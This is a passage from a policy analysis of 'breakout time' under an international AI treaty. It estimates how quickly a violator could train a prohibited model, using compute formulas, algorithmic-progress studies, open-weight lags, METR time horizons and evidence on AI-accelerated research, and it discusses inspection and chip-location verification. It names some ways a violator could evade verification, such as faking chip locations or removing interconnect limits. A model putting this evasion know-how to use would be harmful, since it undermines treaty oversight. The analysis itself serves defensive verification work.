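The 289 days fall to about 208 if efficiency triples each year, 180 if it grows sixfold and 129 if it grows sixtyfold. Going from threefold to sixtyfold growth shortens the run by only 38%, because the run ends before most of the year's improvements arrive.

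It is optimistic to assume that a violator can adopt every improvement during the run, since a new model design usually means starting again. A violator that has to settle on a method at the start might finish sooner by waiting. At threefold growth, it should start immediately and would finish in 289 days. At sixfold growth, it should wait 71 days and would finish on day 275. At sixtyfold growth, it should wait 105 days and would finish on day 194.

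The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Training time in days |
|---|---|
| No change | 289 |
| Utilisation of 30% | 386 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 231 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 208 |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 180 |
| Algorithms improve 60-fold a year | 129 |
| 100,000 chips | 29 |
| A permitted model needs only 10^25 FLOP more | 29 |
| The capability needs 10^27 FLOP | 2,894 |

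A tenfold error in the computation required changes the estimated breakout time as much as a tenfold error in the number of chips. The computation is harder to estimate, though, because nobody knows how much a given dangerous ability requires. Errors in utilisation matter much less, because engineers can usually estimate utilisation to within a few tens of per cent.

The example also assumes that no chips fail and that the first attempt works. If the run fails halfway and has to restart, the violator loses 145 days. On the other hand, an H100 works about twice as fast when it stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, so a developer who can train that way might need only half the time.

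### How much computation a violator needs

Past training runs give a sense of scale. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The cluster in the example could repeat either run in about two weeks. Many developers don't publish their figures, so outsiders have confident estimates for only some models. An inspectorate needs to know how much computation it would take to develop a prohibited ability, and even a complete list of past runs would not include that figure.

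That number falls as methods improve, and researchers disagree about how fast. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assumed comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the main training run before any post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes similar yearly estimates of about threefold, about fourfold (from Anthropic's Dario Amodei) and 2.8-fold (a halving every eight months).

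Newer work that includes some post-training gives higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k is the gain from using more computation with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models average 0.168, and the estimated rise in b among leading models is 0.297 a year. At these values, the computation needed for a given score falls about sixfold each year.

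Small errors in k make a large difference because k is in the exponent. If b rose at the same rate but k were 0.12, as in the third LLaMA family, the fall would be twelvefold. If k were 0.20, as in the second family, it would be 4.4-fold. Across all three families, the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. When Ho and colleagues looked only at models that used the most efficient methods of their time, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

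The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty also originated. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher estimated how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. For each of several capability levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was nearly 60-fold.

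The individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic said this spread was a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed the high result on two notoriously inefficient models. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point about them. Other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models use extra computation when they answer, which a count of training computation leaves out.

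The two disagreed less than it might appear. Both thought that threefold was too low, and both thought a roughly 13-fold fall over the year to September 2026 was quite likely for one level of ability. Scher guessed that the general rate was 20-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
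| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His rough best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. All these estimates rely on data from models that companies chose to build, which can bias the results. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that the estimates are too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, and too high if those developers use less.

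### Which efficiency estimate to use

Scher's catch-up rate applies best to a capability that some earlier model had, for instance one that was later deleted under an agreement. The violator then knows that the capability is achievable and may have kept text the old model wrote, which makes good training data. Progress could be slower toward a capability that no model has reached.

The efficiency gain from new methods may also depend on the size of the run. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a modern model design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, a secret project with few chips would benefit less from new methods than the leading companies do. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in the example.

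The published rates come from an industry in which many well-funded companies test ideas at once. A secret team with 10,000 chips would probably improve its methods more slowly, unless it could copy from others or AI did much of the research. Threefold or sixfold therefore seems a more sensible assumption for a single run than sixtyfold.

The choice of rate matters much more for how long an estimate stays valid. A run that takes 289 days with today's methods would take 96 days with next year's if the requirement falls threefold, 48 if it falls sixfold and 5 if it falls sixtyfold. If an inspectorate recalculates only once a year, a schedule of quarterly visits could therefore become useless by the end of the year.

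Limits on hardware go out of date in the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to give the same protection. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to one chip after two and a half years, or after about 19 months if the yearly improvement were sixfold and about 8 months if it were sixtyfold. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers.

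Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven in one step. A schedule based on average progress would not account for such a jump.

### Starting from a permitted model

The 29-day route assumes that a permitted model needs only a tenth of the computation. Evidence on post-training makes this plausible. Epoch AI lists several post-training methods that usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. It puts the equivalent gain from early reasoning training at about tenfold on some tests of science and mathematics. These gains apply to particular tasks, so they don't show that a tenth would be enough for any particular prohibited capability.

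An existing model can also help to train a new one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its performance with 3% of the training computation. Low figures like this leave out the computation used to train the larger model. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* similarly suggested that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first using about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on GPT-4.5.

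This matters a great deal for an agreement that allows strong models to remain in use. Improvements in algorithms hardly affect the 29-day route because it is so short. Even if algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, the route would still take 25 days.

### How many chips a violator could gather

Smugglers have already moved far more computing power than ten thousand H100s. If a single project had all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate for China and ran them at 40% utilization, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 10 days at the low end of the estimate and in less than 2 at the high end. Smuggled chips go to many buyers in many places, so almost certainly no single project has them all, and the estimate is better read as an upper limit on what a government could gather from that source.

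Scattered chips are still a concern. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let several data centres work as one. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, since small data centres may be hard to recognise.

In September 2026, the public database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is probably ordinary commercial capacity that nobody has mapped yet. Until it is mapped, analysts can't find out how many chips are hidden by subtracting the known ones from total production.

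Counting sites would not help much either, since they differ so much in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Stocks are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If the violator's cluster grew at that pace, a run that takes 289 days today would take 88 days next year, and only 29 if algorithms also became three times more efficient. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time from 12 months to under 6 over a two-year pause.

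### How long construction takes

A violator without a suitable site has to build one. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large American sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Construction can be faster. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which found that xAI reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other developers took around 15 months for large training clusters.

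These dates are approximate. Epoch AI takes the start of construction from permits or from satellite images of cleared land. It generally assumes a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. Clouds can hide a site, sharp images are infrequent, and companies mean different things by "operational". An error of a few weeks matters less for a two-year project than for a breakout that might take four months in total.

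Cost and electricity limit who could build at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts, the upper estimate of what all American AI data centres will need by late 2027, would be about 2.5% of China's average generation capacity but half of France's. A country like France could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites.

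The cluster in the example is far smaller. Ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling draw roughly 15 megawatts, so a violator might put them in a converted factory with a good grid connection. Construction delays therefore offer little protection against a project of this size, or against a state that builds a site openly for legal work and diverts it later.

### A notice period based on building time

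Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction times to work out how much notice a country should have to give before it leaves an agreement that caps training computation. He imagines a state outside the agreement that used to be far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.

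He assumes the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took only about 4, so he recommends a notice period of 4 months. This is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of 4 months or less.

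The figure depends on members being unable to prevent or predict the outsider's expansion. Finke notes that large-scale chip monitoring might change this, and that construction could become faster. His comparison also covers only the time until construction is finished. The outsider would still have to train its model, so members with four months' notice would have some time to spare.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal to guard against a member that leaves in order to build something forbidden. But if the threat comes from an outsider that needs four months to build, law-abiding members would remain bound for eight months after the outsider's site was ready. The same estimate of building time can therefore support a short or long notice period, depending on whether the parties fear outsiders or departing members more.

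### Limits inside declared data centres

The limits on connections between groups of chips, described earlier for Plan A, would also lengthen breakout time. Scher and Thiergart, who favour such limits, give an example in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines, but not access to the company's code.

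Such a limit lowers utilisation in the formula. If it cut utilisation from 40% to 4%, the 289-day run would take nearly eight years. The tenfold reduction is only an illustration, and a violator would look for training methods that need less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a guess, made after about a week's work, that getting round sufficiently strict limits would take at least a year unless AI was rapidly speeding up research.

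That year would lengthen breakout only if the research was forbidden and inspectors could notice it. A team that developed the methods legally, or before the agreement began, would have them ready on the first day of a breakout.

The limits work best against a company that cheats while inspectors are still visiting. A government that expels the inspectors can reconnect the cables, so in an open breakout the limits add only the time needed to reconnect them. If that took a month, the 289 days would become about 319. To make the limits harder to remove, Scher and Thiergart discuss a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that would control which other chips it can communicate with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. None of these measures affects chips at undeclared sites.

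### Measurements that would narrow the estimate

The most useful experiment would measure how far a permitted model is from the prohibited capability. An inspectorate could give a trusted team the model, a fixed number of chips and a few weeks, and ask it to get the model as close as possible to a warning level set below the prohibited capability. The team would have to work on a secure cluster and would delete the resulting model. The experiment would show directly how much a small effort can achieve, though a more talented team might do better.

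For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI suggests testing individual methods at larger scales than experiments have so far, measuring gains from post-training, and finding out how much research slows when scientists lack computing power. The last would help show whether the rates in the table apply to a secret project. Developers could help by telling auditors how much computation they actually used for each model, including computation used for any larger model that helped to train it.

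Choussat and Khoja propose comparing factory output with declared stocks, which would narrow the estimate of hidden chips. A fivefold error in the estimate of one project's chips would cause a fivefold error in its estimated training time. Tests on deliberately slowed or widely separated clusters would show what utilisation a violator could achieve.

Some of these measurements affect the estimate much more than others. Learning that utilisation is 50% rather than 40% would cut the estimate for the 29-day route by about six days. Learning that a permitted model needs only 10^24 more FLOP, rather than 10^25, would cut it to three days.

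## Estimating breakout time from capability trends and AI-assisted research

The formula for training time depends on how much computation a prohibited capability requires, which nobody knows. Analysts can instead start from what models can already do and estimate how long the remaining progress would take. They can compare the leader with its followers, extend a trend, time a team at work, or ask experts. In each case, they also have to allow for AI speeding up the research.

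### How far followers trail the leader

A developer's lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of ability and the developer reaching it too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures lags with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and found the last date on which the world's best model at the time was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

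The lag depends on the word "significantly". Because scores are uncertain, the researchers re-estimated them many times from resampled test results. They counted an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these comparisons. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Most other comparisons give longer lags. Two of them, one in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only cyber capabilities.

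| Followers compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models in cyber, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models in cyber, AISI | 4 to 7 months |

The lag between open-weight and leading models can depend on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about level with a leading model from February on narrow cyber tasks, a lag of about four months. On longer exercises, it was only about level with a leading model from November 2025, a lag of about seven months. An agreement that prohibits long autonomous attacks would need to use the seven-month lag.

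Open-weight models are probably further behind the leading companies' models than measured lags suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more to public tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may run the open models through outside services that don't bring out their best performance.

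### From a lag to a catch-up time

A lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities, while breakout time depends on how fast the follower can advance from now on. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) makes this distinction for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The pseudonymous analyst gave the model a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier.

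Projecting forward gives a longer time. The analyst estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and projected that the trend among leading Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The trend for Moonshot's models alone gives 8.6 months.

If the leader stops, the follower's catch-up time is roughly the remaining gap divided by the follower's rate of progress. In Epoch AI's study, the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would close such a gap in about seven months. If its rate of progress halved after the leader stopped, it would need about fourteen months.

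There is good reason to expect some slowing, because followers learn from leaders. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how developers with little computing power can keep up. They can copy methods they learn from publications, gossip or new hires. They can also use distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ho thinks distillation might reduce the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for narrow ones.

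Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. An agreement that halts training but leaves the leader's models on sale would therefore let the follower keep distilling them until it had nearly caught up. Copying new methods would become less useful sooner than distillation, since the leader would produce fewer of them. In Gan's model, this effect makes catching up take twice the raw lead.

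A violator trying to exceed the permitted ceiling has no finished model to copy. Ho doubts that developers with a tenth of the leader's computing power would discover new methods faster than the leader does. For a capability that no model has yet, the lag is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of breakout time. But a violator that has stolen or secretly kept a stronger model may need almost no time.

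Lags are better evidence of how quickly an ability spreads once it exists. According to Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release. People may not be able to train such models at home, but inspectors would have little control over who runs them.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The second method uses a measure from METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so the time to reach a longer one is

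time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

If the permitted models have a horizon of 16 hours and the danger begins at a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon must double 3.4 times before models become dangerous. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each based on a trend that starts at a different date.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
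|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 443 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 301 days |

Changing only the starting year more than doubles the estimate. The target is also arbitrary, because nobody has shown that a model with a 50% chance of completing a month's work has any particular prohibited capability.

The starting point is hard to measure too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, so the extrapolation starts where the reliable measurements end. Even below that level, the uncertainty is large. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That range spans 3.5 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 to 167 hours.

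Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's January set had 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its old set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. This change shortens the estimate in the table by almost four months.

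Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at under 4 minutes, so it includes growth across this easier range. A forecast for much longer tasks should probably not assume that this growth will be repeated.

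A 50% success rate may also be too low a standard. A violator can retry a task after an obvious failure, such as a program crash, but needs more reliable models when the failure is a wrong conclusion that nobody notices. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of only 70 minutes at 80% reliability. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would take 338 days to grow from 12 hours to a working month at 50% reliability, but 637 days to grow from 70 minutes to a working month at 80%. It is reasonable to assume the same doubling time for both because, as METR notes, the two trends are very similar.

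### Clean tasks and messy work

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the answer.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the trend badly misleading. He cites new internal data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI, which show models completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend had predicted.

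METR has begun to address the problem. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

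Naam's objection applies most strongly to a violator who wants AI to run the whole project. A team of skilled people can choose the research direction themselves and leave the well-defined coding to AI, so the AI's weak judgement would slow them down less.

As with algorithmic progress, a covert team would probably move more slowly than the industry as a whole. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that a team with a tenth of the computing power would need about 900 days instead of 301.

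### Timing a team at work

A timed trial would measure what one team could do with a permitted model, which lags and trends do not. One version, described earlier, is to have a trusted team bring the model as close as it can to a warning level. The result would already include any help the team gets from AI.

The closest evidence comes from work with other aims. DeepSeek, the company behind DeepSeek-R1, trained smaller models on R1's answers, and Ho has compared the results:

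| Model | Size in active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Ho also expressed the gains as savings in pre-training computation, which were several-fold for GPQA but more than a hundredfold for MATH. A trial's estimate of breakout time could therefore be far off if its designers chose the wrong test, so they would have to test abilities close to the prohibited one.

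Another example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. The academics already knew that a solution existed, whereas a team working towards an entirely new capability would not.

None of these projects was designed to measure breakout time. They had no fixed budget, deadline or defined prohibited capability, and as a sample they leave out teams that tried and failed.

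A proper trial would also need enough teams. Suppose five teams work for 30 days and none reaches the warning level. If they are typical, the inspectorate can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such teams would succeed. Twenty failures would lower that limit to 14%, and getting it below 5% would take 59. Running that many trials would be very expensive, and recording each team's progress is probably a better use of the money than counting successes.

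Estimating breakout time from partial progress still involves a guess. A team that makes 30% of the required progress in 30 days would take 100 days in total at a steady pace. The actual time may be longer, because teams tend to try the easiest improvements first, or shorter, if the improved model helps with the remaining work. A longer trial would reduce this uncertainty, but the tools available to a violator might improve before it ended.

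### Asking experts

The fourth method is structured expert judgement. Organisers divide the breakout into steps and ask each expert for a low, middle and high estimate of how long each step would take. The experts then see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The organisers can give more weight to experts who did well on similar questions with known answers.

An inspectorate that receives only the average of experts' estimates may not know how likely a much faster breakout is. Suppose one expert gives a median estimate of 6 months and is almost certain that breakout takes between 3 and 12, while another gives a median of 24 months and is almost certain that it takes between 12 and 48. The average of the two medians is 15 months, but if each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one in four chance that breakout takes less than 6 months.

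Recent forecasts of test scores have been fairly good. Before Epoch AI published its first results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 guessed an ECI score of 156 to 157, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's online community expected 158 to 159. The preliminary score was 155.5. All three forecasts were too high, but even the worst was off by only about three months of progress at Moonshot's usual pace.

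Estimates of China's lag in cyber capabilities have also been roughly right. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on several tests, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly the lead could shrink. But scaling01 points out that none of the tests Moonshot published were for cyber. The later estimates for Chinese models, of four to seven and six to seven months, suggest that Amodei's range was somewhat too long.

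Forecasters did worse at predicting how much AI would speed up research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up either. In November, METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

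People even disagree about whether a forecast came true. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks models are far behind it on real tasks. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz looks at how fast a company's models improve and Naam looks at what the models can do unaided. An inspectorate would therefore have to ask its experts about something it could check within months, such as the result of a particular trial.

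### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR based its November estimate on the best access that any outside group has described. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

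METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Shortly before, Anthropic's reports had given lower figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. An inspectorate that estimates breakout time from public models would therefore notice an acceleration late.

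METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. If the original pace was 1 and the doubled pace is 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. A project that takes Anthropic 12 months with AI would then take 20 months without it.

Employees believed AI helped them far more. In informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly through AI-assisted work rather than work AI did entirely on its own.

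The finding has serious limitations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like an acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Even so, the result matters for policy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without human help. One doubling, measured with this much uncertainty, is too little evidence to support that estimate.

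### What faster research does to the inspection window

In the earlier example, breakout takes 180 days, and analysis and response take 90. Suppose an analyst estimated the 180 days from the pace of progress before October 2025. The next table shows what happens if a violator gets the speed-ups in METR's range. The last two columns assume that half of the 180 days is a training run that AI cannot shorten.

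| Speed-up | Breakout time if all the work speeds up | Detection window | Breakout time if half speeds up | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| 1.3 times | 138 days | 48 days | 159 days | 69 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | None | 135 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 60 days | None | 120 days | 30 days |

METR's figure already includes the time Anthropic's researchers spend waiting for computers. A covert team with few chips would wait longer. According to Epoch AI, most computing power at AI companies goes to experiments, so a team that used AI to produce twice as many ideas might be unable to test the extra ones. The covert team would also have fewer chips to run its AI assistants. Its speed-up would probably be smaller than Anthropic's, although nobody has measured it.

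Under an agreement with a ceiling, the violator starts with whatever help the permitted models provide. Each stronger model it trains may then speed up the rest of the work. If the pace doubles every D months, a project that would take T₀ months at the initial pace takes

T = D × log₂(1 + T₀ ln 2 / D)

A 12-month project would take 9.1 months if its pace doubled every year, and 7.5 months if it doubled every six months. The feedback during a single breakout therefore matters less than the help the violator has from the start. If the permitted models already double the pace, a project that would take 12 months without AI takes 6, even if the pace never increases again. Lowering the ceiling on permitted models reduces that initial help, provided that the violator hasn't kept a copy of a stronger model.

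Whether the pace will keep increasing depends largely on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of them changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check it.

### Evidence that would settle the pace

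A controlled trial would provide the most direct evidence. Organisers would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with the newest permitted model, an older model or none, and give some teams ten times as many chips as others. If the newest model helped teams with few chips as much as those with many, inspectors would have to assume that covert projects get a speed-up similar to Anthropic's. If teams with few chips gained almost nothing, limits on chips would protect breakout time even as the permitted models improved.

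Repeating METR's investigation could show whether the acceleration is continuing, if the second estimate has a narrower range. If AI's help keeps compounding at the recent rate, progress at Anthropic in October 2027 should be about four times as fast as before October 2025. If the gain happened only once, progress should still be about twice as fast. METR's present range is too wide to distinguish between these cases. An inspectorate should see the unredacted data, under whatever confidentiality rules the company needs.

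Companies could also report what share of the tasks they delegate to AI needs no correction, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. These figures would test Naam's claim across the industry and replace part of the extrapolation from clean tasks.

Researchers can test how much the lag between developers depends on copying when a company keeps a new model entirely to itself for, say, six months, by checking whether its competitors slow down. A clear slowdown would mean that followers usually stay within four to seven months of the leader in large part by copying, and that they would need considerably longer to catch up with a leader that had paused and withdrawn its models from sale.

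## How long detection and response take

An estimate of breakout time is useful only alongside an estimate of how long the other parties need to notice a breach, confirm it and act. The running example allowed 90 of its 180 days for analysis and response, but that figure was an assumption. The real delay depends heavily on whether the breach happens at a site the inspectors know about.

### Declared sites

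Under the Iran deal, which the UN Security Council endorsed in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, inspectors could request daily access to Natanz, Iran's only permitted enrichment site. They could also install instruments that measured enrichment continuously and seals that electronically transmitted whether they had been opened. Together, these measures could have allowed inspectors to detect a forbidden change at Natanz within days.

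Data centres have no such meter. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting the chips and using cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips compute is harder. They doubt that inspectors could classify the work from power use alone if a government was trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn how each kind of job uses power.

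In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They rate agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after the same effort. Until the verification technology is ready, analysis time at declared sites will depend mostly on how quickly people can read records and question staff, as in whole-lab inspection.

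### Hidden sites

Detecting a hidden site starts with someone suspecting that it exists. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate problem from checking that known data centres have accounted for all their work. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

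The human layers are the only ones that governments could use with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect both methods to work, because arms inspectors have used them before. They may be right about a company whose engineers change jobs every few years, but Baker and colleagues' caution seems better founded for a small military project with hand-picked staff who risk prison.

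Both groups also want to track the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is. Servers in known places send it a message and time the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The next check could reveal that someone had moved a registered chip to another continent. But a violator who extracted the secret key that signs the replies could fake the location, and the method does not cover chips that went missing before the register existed.

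Harack and colleagues think that without the other side's cooperation, governments can see only roughly what it is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and electricity. Satellites and spies might therefore reveal a large building programme, but they can't reliably show what the computers in those buildings are doing.

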